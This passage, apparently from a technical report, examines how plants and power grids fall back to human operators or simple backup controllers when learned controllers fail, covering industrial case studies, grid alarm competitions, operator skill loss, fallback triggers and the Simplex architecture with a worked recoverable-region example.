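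The earlier model gives much less protection when the fault lies outside the new model. Both models presumably read the same sensors and send their commands through the same link to the DCS. A level sensor that reads high would give both the wrong input, and a failed computer or broken link would stop both. An operator may spot the bad reading by comparing it with other instruments, and can set the valves from the DCS without the AI's computer. Both models were also trained on a simulator, so both could fail in a rare condition that the simulator misrepresents. Counting the earlier model and manual operation as two independent fallbacks is likely to overestimate the plant's protection, because in many of the worst cases only manual operation would be left.

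An earlier version can also stop fitting the plant when engineers modify the equipment. The evidence from Yokkaichi is inconsistent. Yokogawa said in its 2023 announcement that one of the controller's strengths was that the same model could remain in use after modifications during a routine shutdown. In a later customer story, it said that a new, more stable version began operation in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day trial.

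Both statements could be true. The old model may have worked on the modified plant before engineers replaced it with a better one, or the announcement may refer to another shutdown. But if the new version took over as soon as the plant restarted, the old one may never have controlled the modified column for long. It would then be a weaker example of a model that kept working after its plant changed. Owners who keep old versions as backups need to know how long those versions remain usable.

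### Keeping the decision with the operator

The German company Evonik Oxeno has taken a different approach with COMPAS, a system Evonik described in November 2026. COMPAS is used at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, and one of its applications is 1-butene production. Like butadiene, 1-butene has to be separated from a mixture of similar hydrocarbons, which takes a lot of energy.

The COMPAS team simulated more than a million operating scenarios with physics-based models that it had checked against plant data. It then trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. The system reads current process data and recommends an efficient operating point on a dashboard, and the operator makes the final decision. In the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6%.

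If COMPAS fails, the operators lose its advice, but nobody has to take over because they were already running the plant. They may become slower at finding the most efficient operating point themselves. That would waste some energy, but going back to the old consumption would raise specific steam use by only about 6% (1 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 1.06).

The difference between 6% and 40% doesn't measure the savings lost by keeping the operator, because the plants, baselines and tasks differ. Recommending an operating point leaves moment-to-moment control to the existing system, so operators can probably keep up with the advice. At Yokkaichi, operators in a permanent advisory mode would have had to type in valve settings about 96 times a day, and the project was undertaken partly to relieve them of that work.

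### What other plants return to

ENEOS Corporation, the parent company of ENEOS Materials, runs two larger learned controllers at its Kawasaki refinery with the AI company Preferred Networks. The first has controlled a butadiene extraction unit since January 2023 and adjusts nine valves simultaneously, according to Asian Downstream Insights' *ENEOS and PFN begin continuous operation of AI-based autonomous petrochemical plant system*. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) describes the second, which began running a crude oil distillation unit in January 2024. This controller monitors 24 key variables and adjusts 13 valves, including when the unit switches from one crude oil to another.

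The companies do not say in either announcement what takes over if the AI stops. They compare both systems with manual operation, so that is the most likely fallback. Taking over nine or thirteen valves at once would be much harder than taking over two, unless simpler control loops can hold most of them steady for a while. ENEOS aims for automatic operation "independent of human skills" as experienced operators become fewer, but a manual fallback would still depend on those skills.

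An earlier design by the same two companies, also among the 2021 worked examples, required the AI to indicate when the plant had moved outside the range of its training. This is a sensible trigger for calling on operators, but those plant states would tend to be unusual for them too.

The number of simultaneous takeovers could also grow as plants put more jobs under AI control. Yokogawa has since installed several coordinated FKDPP agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they directly control the removal of acid gases, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025). The Yokkaichi team asked younger colleagues where else they would like AI control and got more suggestions than it expected. If each job needs five minutes of an operator's attention in every fifteen, one operator can cover three jobs. A fault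 in a shared computer that returns six jobs to manual control would then require two operators at once, and a plant that has reduced its shifts to suit normal running may not have the second.

Imubit, a US vendor with more than 100 closed-loop controllers deployed, explains more clearly what keeps running when its AI is off. Its controllers choose setpoints within limits set by the plant's engineers and send them to the existing APC or DCS. Rohe explains in *Closed-loop AI and process control* that the DCS keeps running the basic loops while APC keeps the unit within its constraints. Imubit says operators can take over at any time, and Buenemann writes in *Answers to common questions about closed-loop AI control* that the controller switches itself off if an instrument fails unexpectedly.

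This arrangement is more like the one at the cooling plants than the one at Yokkaichi. Its advantage depends on the underlying APC still working well, and APC installations can deteriorate too.

The fallback may also get used while Imubit's controllers are being retrained. Buenemann says that if a major overhaul changes a unit, the slowest part of retraining is collecting enough data across the new range of operation. If the AI stays off in the meantime, the operators and the older control layers have to run the unit, possibly for weeks. Yokkaichi's simulator-trained model may not need such a gap, which is better for production but gives operators one less chance to practice.

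At least one refinery has used its learned controllers to train operators. The refining magazine PTQ (2025) reports that operators at Big West used the AI models offline to practise for upsets such as feed changes, cooling disruptions and limits on reflux, the liquid returned to the top of a column. They entered their own responses and competed to stabilise the unit with the best economic result while keeping the products within specification. PTQ credits the sessions with improving practical skills, and the refinery extended them to other units. A learned model may be inaccurate for upsets that were rare in its training data, so operators could practise a response that would not work well on the real unit.

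Yokkaichi could do something similar, since the team built a simulator of the column to train the AI. An operator could run the simulated column by hand for a shift, and engineers could compare the level and steam use with records from before 2022. This would provide the missing measurement of manual skill without risking any butadiene.

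## Power grids: human operators behind learned tools

At the cooling plants and Yokkaichi, people handed control to a learned controller and kept the old method in reserve. Grid operators mostly still make the decisions themselves, using learned tools to forecast, sort alarms or suggest actions. The human fallback is therefore in use every shift, which should keep it in better condition than a set of rules that nobody runs, though this depends on how much of the thinking the operators still do.

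### What the control room does

Operators in a transmission control room keep a high-voltage network within its limits as demand, weather and faults change. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, has about 1,250 generating units, more than 142 GW of capacity and 27 million customers (ERCOT, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025).

Much of this work has been automatic for decades. The fastest layer consists of protection relays, which measure current and voltage on a line and open the circuit breakers when they detect a fault, usually within about a tenth of a second. A relay is a safety interlock that acts too quickly for an operator to replace it.

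Automatic generation control (AGC) works every few seconds. It adjusts power stations so that each control area covers its own demand and helps hold the grid's frequency. In North America it does this by driving a number called the area control error towards zero:

ACE = (NIₐ − NIₛ) − 10B(Fₐ − Fₛ)

NIₐ and NIₛ are the area's actual and scheduled net exports in megawatts, Fₐ and Fₛ are the actual and scheduled frequency, and B is a negative constant for the area in megawatts per 0.1 Hz. Suppose an area with B = −200 is importing 100 MW more than planned while the frequency is 0.02 Hz low. The error is −100 − 40 = −140 MW, so AGC signals the area's power stations to produce 140 MW more. If AGC fails, operators can phone the power stations, which is slower and less precise.

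Above AGC, a dispatch program recalculates the cheapest safe output for each generator, about every five minutes in Texas. The program has no learned components, but it shows how long a fault in an automatic layer can go unnoticed. ERCOT traces most price anomalies in its real-time market to bad input data for this program. It reports that some problems could go undetected for more than six months, even though it has a team assigned to find them.

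Human operators do most of the rest. They reroute power by switching lines in and out and rearranging connections at substations. They order redispatch, in which one generator produces less and another more, to relieve an overloaded line. If nothing else works, they shed load, cutting off some customers to save the rest of the system (relays also do this automatically if the frequency falls far enough). Operators plan these actions around the "N-1" rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single line or generator. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that people make the vast majority of real-time decisions, relying on experience and written procedures.

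### What learned tools do there now

Forecasting is the best established use of learned tools in power grids. ERCOT has deployed tools that average the results of several models to predict how much charge the grid's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, from two hours to a week ahead. If a forecast fails, nobody has to take over the grid, but operators do have to notice the failure. A forecast that gradually becomes inaccurate is harder to spot than one that stops arriving. ERCOT warns that its models need continuous tuning because the grid keeps changing.

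Contingency screening, the routine check of what would happen after each possible fault, is a natural next use for machine learning. ERCOT limits how much it studies in real time because the full calculation is slow, and it lists machine learning as a way to study more. In 2025, both this and advising operators in an emergency were still potential uses.

A wider survey suggests a similar order of maturity, though it is now old. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* reports the findings of a working group set up by CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers. Between late 2022 and early 2023, the group surveyed 109 people in 26 countries, 58 of them from system operators, about the AI they used or were considering. It also questioned five system operators and one vendor in more detail. It then chose five use cases for their maturity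 and the industry's interest in them. Four were renewable energy forecasting, security assessment, alarm management and visual inspection, and the fifth, congestion management, is the only one that involves choosing actions on the network.

The group also borrowed a warning from finance, where AI spread earlier, that people who oversee fewer decisions come to understand less about what the automated ones do. This is an analogy, not a measurement from control rooms, but it fits Bainbridge's argument and comes from a group drawn largely from the power industry.

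Conversational tools for operators are newer. The US research institute EPRI offers a language-model application that answers questions about alarms and grid data and, according to EPRI (2026), keeps the operational data separate from the model. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a similar alarm tool that runs on the control centre's own computers. In Germany, the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST has built GridCompanion, an assistant that analyses the state of the grid but does not intervene in it. According to VDE (2026), it was built partly because many grid operators are short of experienced staff. If the assistant failed, the existing staff would have to manage without it.

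Grid operators firmly defend the human role. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C., held a conference on AI in October 2026. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), wrote, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid," and added that the operator's discretion matters more than ever. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, likewise said in its November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations that the operator has the final say.

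This caution has practical reasons besides safety. ERCOT blames slow adoption partly on models that nobody can interpret. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. In China the obstacle is partly legal. Gao Hongchao, who works on a national project on virtual power plants (groups of small power sources and flexible customers that a computer manages as one), told Dialogue Earth in *How far can AI improve China’s power grid?* that current law provides no way to assign responsibility for an AI tool's errors. Chinese grids mostly use AI to assist dispatch decisions.

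After Typhoon Co-may came ashore in July 2025, the dispatcher on duty in the city of Jiaxing handled a tripped line with the help of Qihang, which China Daily (2025) calls an "AI-powered virtual chief dispatcher". Despite that title, Qihang's role is to assist the human dispatcher by detecting anomalies and supporting decisions.

### Where learned systems act on their own

Closed-loop control does exist, mostly at the edges of the grid, where one operator can hand over a small area or a single asset.

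In the Chinese city of Qingdao, the local branch of State Grid runs what it calls an autonomous microgrid. According to its press release in the Global Times, the system cut the average time to restore power within a zone from three hours to less than two minutes. It is not clear how much of this control is learned and how much is ordinary programmed switching. Either way, if the automation failed, dispatchers and field crews would presumably have to restore power themselves, which would take about three hours, or about 90 times as long, even if they were as quick as before.

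Envision, a Chinese energy company, supplies the AI for a 12.8 GWh group of battery storage plants. ESS News' *World’s largest AI-powered 12.8 GWh battery storage cluster comes online in China* (2026) describes a closed loop in which software agents forecast, schedule, trade and learn from the results. The system's tasks run at very different speeds, so they need different fallbacks. A person could take over the trading and enter a cautious charging schedule by hand. But the system also includes "grid-forming" agents. A grid-forming battery helps set the voltage and frequency around it, which requires corrections within fractions of a second. If a learned component fails in that layer, only the battery's built-in controls can act in time.

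Voltage control is the task researchers have studied most closely with a transmission operator's needs in mind. Diao, Wang and colleagues trained an agent called Grid Mind in simulation and tested it on a small benchmark network in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Shi, Zhang and colleagues still called practical deployment "nascent" in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024). Several of them work at ISO New England, the grid operator for six US states, and they tried the method on its network model.

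Their agent earned a reward for bringing every voltage back within 5% of its nominal value. They trained it on 20 selected outages, then tested it on ten new ones in 5,000 simulated scenarios. It corrected the voltages in a single step every time. In a separate test on a synthetic 200-bus network (a bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect), agents trained on a model with errors of up to 20% in every line's impedance still corrected the voltages on an accurate model.

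These good results weaken the objection that the model can't be trusted, but another result from the same study is more relevant to fallbacks. Shi and colleagues had agents correct voltages by adjusting transformers whose ratio can change in steps. One agent, whose reward gave it no reason to limit these changes, made 16 or 17 of them in 98% of 10,000 test cases. When the reward favoured leaving equipment alone, a comparable agent needed ten or fewer in 62% of cases. An operator who took over from the first agent would find nearly every transformer in a new position, with no simple explanation. The second agent would leave the grid in a state that is easier to understand, so the choice of reward affects the handover as well as the wear on equipment.

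Switching off such an agent should not cause an immediate problem, at least where it sets generator voltages, because each generator's automatic regulator would keep holding the last setpoint, as the PID loops do in a cooling plant. The operator would then have until the next large change in demand or the next line outage to resume choosing setpoints.

### Teaching an agent to call for help

If a learned agent ran a transmission network, human operators would need to know when to step in. RTE, France's transmission operator, has explored this through a series of competitions called "Learning to Run a Power Network", in which entrants submit agents that operate a simulated grid. The 2021 edition let agents call a person, and Marot and colleagues describe its design and results.

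The test grid was a third of a standard 118-bus benchmark. Every five minutes the agent could reconnect lines, rearrange substations or change generators' output, using more than 70,000 discrete actions. A line that stayed overloaded for too long, for instance 15 minutes, disconnected automatically, and its power shifted to neighbouring lines. A simulated opponent also disconnected a line about once a day for two to eight hours. If any customers lost supply, the run ended in failure.

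At any step the agent could raise an alarm and name one of three regions. To discourage constant alarms, the designers gave the imaginary operator an attention budget. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget refilled at 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three. An agent could raise three alarms in quick succession, but in the long run only about one every 16 hours.

An alarm counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a failure, with 35 minutes as the ideal. The published formula for an alarm raised m minutes ahead was

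score = 100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25)

with a third off for naming the wrong region. A failure without a valid alarm scored −200 and a run without failure scored 100. The alarm score made up 30% of the total and the cost of running the grid the other 70%.

About 100 people took part. The two best agents ran the same 24 simulated weeks:

| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed without failure | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
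| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget to raise an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

The winner did better partly because it searched for sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only when it found none that would relieve the overload. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of these methods, describes a separate alarm module for this purpose. The runner-up reacted more quickly to any overload and used up its alarm budget faster. In one January scenario, it sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the collapse, which was too early to count, and had no budget left for another.

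In all three failures the winner missed, its last alarm came 10 minutes before the blackout, too late under the rules for a person to study the problem. Marot and colleagues found that this often happened just after the opponent disconnected an important high-voltage line. The agent had little to warn about until the disconnection, which left hardly any time before the blackout.

The alarms were also poor at locating the problem. The individual scores fit a squared version of the timing penalty better than the printed formula, and if the squared version was used, only one of the nine valid alarms identified the right region. The winner raised about 80 alarms over roughly 130 simulated days, or 0.63 a day, and gave timely warning of five failures. Some of the other alarms may have been near misses that the agent then handled, but to an operator about fifteen in sixteen would have looked like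 false alarms.

A smaller experiment in the same paper may matter more for the future. The researchers attached a simple rule-based alarm to two agents, one that did nothing and one that searched for good corrective actions. Both agents failed in all 24 simulated months. The alarm gave valid warning of 14 of the idle agent's failures but only 10 of the capable agent's. When the alarm also simulated the loss of vulnerable lines, the figures rose to 21 and 13.

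An agent that takes no action fails for obvious reasons, such as a lost line and an overload that nobody corrects. A capable agent handles those problems, so its remaining failures are the ones it did not predict, and a simple alarm does not predict them either. Marot and colleagues conclude that the alarm may have to be learned too. A learned alarm might work better, but the operator would then depend on one learned system to report the limits of another.

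No human operators took part in the competition. The simulator represented their attention as a number, and an alarm changed nothing on the grid, so the test provides substantial evidence about the fallback trigger but none about how well operators would perform as the fallback. Thirty-five minutes is a designer's estimate of how long a person needs. The actual time might be shorter for someone who plans such actions every day, or longer for someone who has not made a plan alone for a year.

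AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power, rail and air traffic networks, keeps human operators involved. Its grid assistant, AINETUS, combines learned agents with an alarm function and an operator's screen (AI4REALNET, 2026). In *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, Jones (2026) reported its release in June 2026. The project's evaluation plan has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the plan includes simulated failures and cyberattacks, as well as protocols for assessing operators' workload and trust. Work on the agents continues, and *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) presents a new entry for the project's own benchmark.

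### When the operator always agrees

Most of these tools leave the decision with a person. Suppose one of them becomes so good that its operators accept every recommendation.

When a line is overloaded, an operator without the tool has to work out why and think of possible remedies, such as splitting a substation or moving generation from one side of the line to the other. The operator then simulates the promising ones, rejects any that would break the N-1 rule, and decides on the order of switching. With the tool, the operator sees a finished plan beside its predicted effects, checks it, and carries it out.

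Operators still practise checking and switching, but they lose practice in diagnosing problems and finding candidate actions, which are probably the hardest skills to recover under pressure. Nobody can try 70,000 actions by hand, and experienced operators manage because they can quickly tell which few are worth simulating.

Some invented figures show how quickly operators could lose practice at making plans. If six shift teams share 600 congestion problems a year, each team makes about 100 plans a year without the tool. If the teams accept the tool's plan 98% of the time, each makes about two a year. If the tool improves and they accept 99.5% of its plans, each team makes about one plan every two years, and that plan will tend to be for a problem the tool could not solve.

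Approvals also become harder to interpret. If a log shows that operators accepted every recommendation, they may have carefully checked an excellent tool or not checked it at all. The two cases look the same until the tool makes a bad recommendation. Even a careful operator may miss the error if they test the plan in a simulator that uses the same faulty measurements as the tool.

Keeping a person in charge solves the legal problem that Gao described, since somebody is responsible for each action, but it doesn't by itself keep that person able to act without the tool. The US National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) lists "sensitivity to operations", a deep and current understanding of how the system is performing, among the desired qualities of grid operations. An operator can approve good plans for years without having much of that understanding.

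Operators may also learn from the tool, as the Yokkaichi staff believe people can learn from theirs. A tool that explains its plans could be a decent way to learn on a shift with few veterans. But this works best for people who can already judge a plan, and a recruit who has only ever worked with the tool may never learn to do that.

In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), AI4REALNET's researchers discuss GridOptions, a tool that recommends ways to relieve congestion and leaves the operator in full control. They suggest a simple change, letting operators enter their own plan and compare it with the recommended ones. They expect this to support learning and motivation.

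The order probably matters a great deal. An operator who has already seen the answer is likely to enter something close to it, while one who commits first practices the whole task, from diagnosis to finished plan, and gets immediate feedback. Operators don't have time to do this for every overload on a busy shift, but one quiet case per shift would give each of them far more practice than the two plans a year in the example above. The comparisons would also leave a record of how good the unaided plans were and whether they were getting worse.

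## Deciding when to fall back

A fallback trigger can miss a problem, or it can take control from a learned controller that was working well. A missed problem is more dangerous, but false alarms are likely to be far more common because a learned controller makes so many decisions. CISA advises owners to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true ones. A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. If its trigger fires wrongly on one decision in a thousand, and the plant needs the fallback twice a year, about 98% of fallbacks are unnecessary. Operators may then start to ignore the trigger, or raise its threshold so that it misses more real problems.

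### What each trigger misses

The simplest trigger fires when a measurement crosses a limit, as in the Trane trials. It is easy to explain and test, but it fires only after the plant has broken the limit. It also misses a learned controller that wastes energy or wears out equipment while staying within every limit. CISA recommends thresholds for performance as well as safety, which would help catch wasted energy. False alarms usually come from a noisy sensor or a limit set too tightly. After a false alarm, a cooling plant loses some energy savings until the learned controller gets control back. At Yokkaichi, a false alarm would also take up an operator's time.

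A lost-communication trigger reliably catches a controller that has stopped completely, but misses one that still sends commands on schedule while computing them from old data. If the trigger fires every time the network drops out briefly, it causes unnecessary handovers, so engineers usually want it to wait first. How long it can wait depends on what controls the plant in the meantime. A cooling plant whose PID loops hold the last setpoints can probably miss a five-minute cycle without harm, while a column with nobody adjusting its valves has less time.

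The system can also fall back when the learned controller finds no permitted action. This trigger catches conflicts between constraints, but it misses any bad action that the constraints allow. In the Trane controller, enough disagreement among the neural networks could rule out every action, so the trigger could also serve as a rough test of confidence. False alarms usually come from a mistake in the list of constraints, and the fallback may recur until somebody corrects it.

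A low-confidence trigger is meant to act before the learned controller makes a mistake, by detecting conditions unlike those in its training data. *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (2024) describes a building controller that defaults to ordinary rules when uncertainty is high for every plan it has generated. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, develops a more elaborate version for simulated power distribution networks. Several neural networks each predict the range of possible results of the learned controller's action, and their disagreement is the uncertainty score. Clouds passing over solar panels would widen each network's range without necessarily making the networks disagree, so the score mostly reflects gaps in what the networks have learned. If the score reaches a threshold,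 a conventional optimiser takes over.

Zhang collects test states in which the learned controller did clearly worse than a reference controller, then sets the threshold to catch all but a tolerated share of them. With 200 such states and a tolerated miss rate of 5%, the ten with the lowest scores fall below the threshold. The procedure is sensible, but it limits only missed problems, not the number of harmless states that also score above the threshold. The miss rate may also exceed 5% on problems unlike those in the test set, since networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. Each false alarm forfeits whatever the learned controller would have saved over the optimiser. Zhang's simulations also include false measurements, which could mislead the optimiser as well.

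Operators can catch problems for which nobody wrote a rule. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily judge whether a situation was unacceptable, but found it very hard to list all such situations in advance. Operators miss faults that develop too quickly for them to notice, and faults that look like the learned controller's usual odd behaviour. Their false alarms do little harm if the fallback is in good condition. If the Yokkaichi operators had stopped the AI each time they phoned with a question, the trial would have been interrupted and the company would have lost some steam savings, but the operators would have gained some practice.

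These triggers respond to symptoms in the learned controller or in the plant's readings. None tests whether the backup could still recover the plant if it took over now, so a trigger may fire while recovery is still easy or after it has become impossible.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, sets out the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified with a simple backup that engineers trust. The rule for switching between them depends on whether the backup can still recover the system. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis from Sha's group, describes the architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Its original uses, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), were testing new controllers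 on safety-critical systems and updating controllers while they ran.

The switching rule only has to determine where a command would take the plant. If the backup could still recover the plant from there, the command goes through, even if it looks strange. Otherwise the backup takes over. The rule doesn't have to establish whether the command is correct, which Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, points out may be impossible for a complex controller.

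Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a backup based on control laws from the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can stabilise. The 747 laws had been in use for more than 25 years, and plant owners trust their legacy controllers for much the same kind of track record. But 747s were still flying on those laws, so faults in them had a good chance of showing up somewhere, whereas a cooling plant's old rules may not be running anywhere else.

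A backup can be much simpler than a complete controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft ground-collision avoidance system whose backup is one predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull. Both the backup and the switching rule have to run in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller. If the complex controller, the backup and the switching rule share an operating system and it crashes, that protection is no longer guaranteed.

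### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of plant states from which the fallback can still bring the plant back within its limits. It is usually smaller than the set of states within the limits, because physical systems take time to respond. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rover whose backup only brakes. From speed v, with maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. If it needs two metres and a wall is one metre away, it has not yet broken any limit, but the backup can't stop it before it hits the wall.

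To define the region formally, let f(s, a) be the plant's next state after action a in state s, let β(s) be the backup's action in that state, and let U be the set of unsafe states. The recoverable region R is the largest set for which

R ∩ U = ∅, and s ∈ R implies f(s, β(s)) ∈ R

The region R contains no unsafe states, and the plant never leaves it while the backup controller β is in control. The system must switch to the backup whenever the learned controller's action a would take the plant from its current state s to a state outside R, that is, whenever f(s, a) ∉ R. Because the definition of R depends on β, changing the backup can change R even if the rest of the plant stays the same.

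Engineers can compute such a region using an energy-like function, V(x) = xᵀPx, where x lists how far each variable is from its operating point and P is a matrix of weights. If they can prove that V always falls while the backup is in control, the plant can't leave an ellipse of the form V(x) ≤ c. They then look for the largest c that keeps the whole ellipse within the plant's limits. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) explains that for linear plants with linear limits, engineers can find a backup and a switching rule by solving a linear matrix inequality, a standard type of optimisation problem. Nonlinear plants have no such direct method. For plants that mix continuous motion with discrete modes, Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates, which are safety proofs similar to the one based on V.

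An ellipse usually leaves out some states from which the backup could recover, which is safe but makes the backup take over too early. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) start with an ellipse and enlarge the region. They divide the remaining states into cells and compute bounds on where the backup would take the plant from anywhere in each cell. If every path stays within the limits and reaches the ellipse, they add the cell to the region. Otherwise they split the cell and try again.

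### A worked example

The calculation is easiest to follow for a plant with one variable. Let x be the plant's distance from its target, and suppose that

dx/dt = x + u, with u between −1 and 1

This plant is unstable because any deviation grows when u = 0. The backup pushes towards the target as hard as it can, so when x is positive it sets u = −1. Then dx/dt = x − 1, which is negative only if x is below 1. The negative side works the same way, so the backup can recover any x between −1 and 1. If the plant's limits are ±2, a trigger set at the limits would always fire too late, because the backup can't recover the plant once x reaches 1 or −1. At x = 1.5, for example, the plant is within its limits, but x keeps rising even under the strongest push and reaches 2 after about 0.7 time units.

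Suppose the switching rule checks x every 0.1 time units. Between checks, the worst the learned controller can do is set u = +1, which takes the plant from x₀ to

x(0.1) = (x₀ + 1)e^0.1 − 1

This equals 1 when x₀ = 2e^(−0.1) − 1 ≈ 0.81, so control must switch by x = 0.81. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut of shrinking the region by the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time step. Here the fastest rate is 2, so the margin is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.80. If checks happen only every 0.5 time units, control must switch much earlier, because the exact threshold falls to 0.21.

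A rule that predicts the effect of the proposed action can be less cautious than one that assumes the worst case. At x = 0.85, a proposed action of u = 0 would take the plant to 0.94 by the next check, and the backup could still recover it. With u = +1, the plant would reach 1.04, so the backup has to take over.

Suppose the backup's push weakens to 0.8, perhaps because a cooler has lost capacity, while the learned controller can still push the other way at full strength. The recoverable limit falls to 0.8, where the weakened push just balances the plant's own drift. The old threshold of 0.81 is above this limit, so switching there is too late. The correct threshold is 1.8e^(−0.1) − 1 ≈ 0.63.

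Operators could easily misread this failure. If the weakened backup takes over at exactly 0.81, x rises at only 0.01 per time unit at first and takes about three time units to reach 1. The backup would seem to be almost holding the plant, so waiting a little longer would look reasonable. The guarantee holds only while the real backup matches the assumed one, and normal operation might not reveal a mismatch. If the learned controller rarely lets x exceed 0.5, nobody finds out that the threshold is wrong until the plant needs the backup.

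*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses a related problem, a physical fault that changes the plant and invalidates the region. Its monitor estimates how far the plant's behaviour departs from the model and switches to a robust backup when the estimate crosses a threshold. The monitor could detect extra friction from a damaged wheel while the main controller is still running. But the proof assumes that no sensors or actuators fail, so it would not cover a backup that has lost a fifth of its push to a worn actuator. The monitor also can't detect that full strength is unavailable if no recent command has required it.

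*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes allowing learned control only while the assumptions behind it hold. By that standard, an owner who discovers that the backup has weakened should lower the threshold for falling back or suspend the learned controller, even if the plant is running well.

Switching at the right point also requires accurate measurements. If a sensor reads 0.05 too low, the switching threshold has to drop from 0.81 to 0.76. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex architecture to perception, where learned and safety-checked components cooperate, and notes that using different algorithms or types of sensor makes the components less likely to fail together.

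### Switching back

In the traditional design, according to Phan and colleagues, the backup stayed in control permanently after taking over. That may suit the test of a new controller, but a plant could lose months of savings to one false alarm. If the backup returns control too readily, however, control can keep passing back and forth. In the example, a learned controller that regained control at x = 0.80 could push upwards again and reach 0.99 by the next check.

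Phan and colleagues propose two rules to prevent this. The simpler one returns control to the learned controller once the plant is a set distance inside the switching boundary. The other simulates the learned controller from the present state and returns control only if the simulation shows no further switch within a certain number of steps. The simulation seems preferable where a good model exists, because it tests how the learned controller would behave from that state.

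Their design also retrains the neural network while the backup is in control, penalising it for actions that would have left the recoverable region. They tested whether the penalty helps on a simulated inverted pendulum, using two learning algorithms. When the training data replaced each unrecoverable action with the backup's safe one, the resulting controllers took an unrecoverable action in every one of 1,000 test runs. Controllers trained on data that kept the unrecoverable actions and penalised them took none. A network trained only on the backup's corrections may never learn to avoid unrecoverable actions itself.

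Jäger and colleagues return control to the learned controller when V(x) falls below αc. Setting α below 1 can add a margin against rapid switching, but changing it between 0.8 and 1 made no systematic difference in their tests. Their robot had to stay within 1 m of a path and had two backups. The slower one could recover it from more positions, and the faster one could take over once the robot was heading back towards the path.

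Their experiments show how much a safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead always kept the robot within 1 m of the path, despite deliberate faults in the main controller. On the real robot, one-step prediction let it stray by as much as 5 to 11 m, depending on the backup and the path. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and actuator delay. Predicting ten steps ahead was enough for either backup alone, but the two together still exceeded the limit three times, and only fifteen steps worked in every configuration. The researchers found these prediction lengths by trial, so the proof no longer guaranteed safety by itself. The two backups then supervised a neural network trained on human driving, using a twelve-step prediction. The robot stayed within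 0.42 m of the path, with about one brief intervention per run, not counting the start and finish.

Recovery also has to be quick enough to be useful. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing backup designs for setting no deadline for recovery. In the scalar example, the full-strength backup can recover from both x = 0.81 and x = 0.99, but bringing x down to 0.5 takes about one time unit from 0.81 and nearly four from 0.99.

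None of these rules confirms that the fault is gone, because a plant can be back at its target while the drifted sensor or software bug that caused the fallback is still there. It therefore seems sensible to choose how control returns based on what triggered the fallback. Control could return automatically after a brief loss of communication, but after a limit violation somebody should find the cause first, and a manual switch encourages this.

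### Plants too large to map

Computing a recoverable region may be impractical for a large plant. Jäger and colleagues used a robot with only two state variables, its sideways distance from the path and its heading error, and computing the region for one backup took about 100 minutes on a laptop. The work can grow exponentially with the number of variables. If engineers divide each variable into ten ranges, two variables give 100 cells and six give a million. The 50 measurements in the Trane controller would give 10⁵⁰. Many of those measurements are related, so the real problem is smaller, but still far too big for this method.

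Mehmood and colleagues avoid the map by predicting from the plant's present state. At each step, the backup proposes a sequence of commands that starts with the learned controller's next command and leaves the plant in a state where it can safely remain. The switching rule simulates this sequence. If the sequence is safe, the rule stores it and lets the learned controller's command through. If the sequence is unsafe, or the calculation takes too long, the plant follows the sequence stored at the previous step. The learned controller can resume control as soon as a new sequence passes the check.

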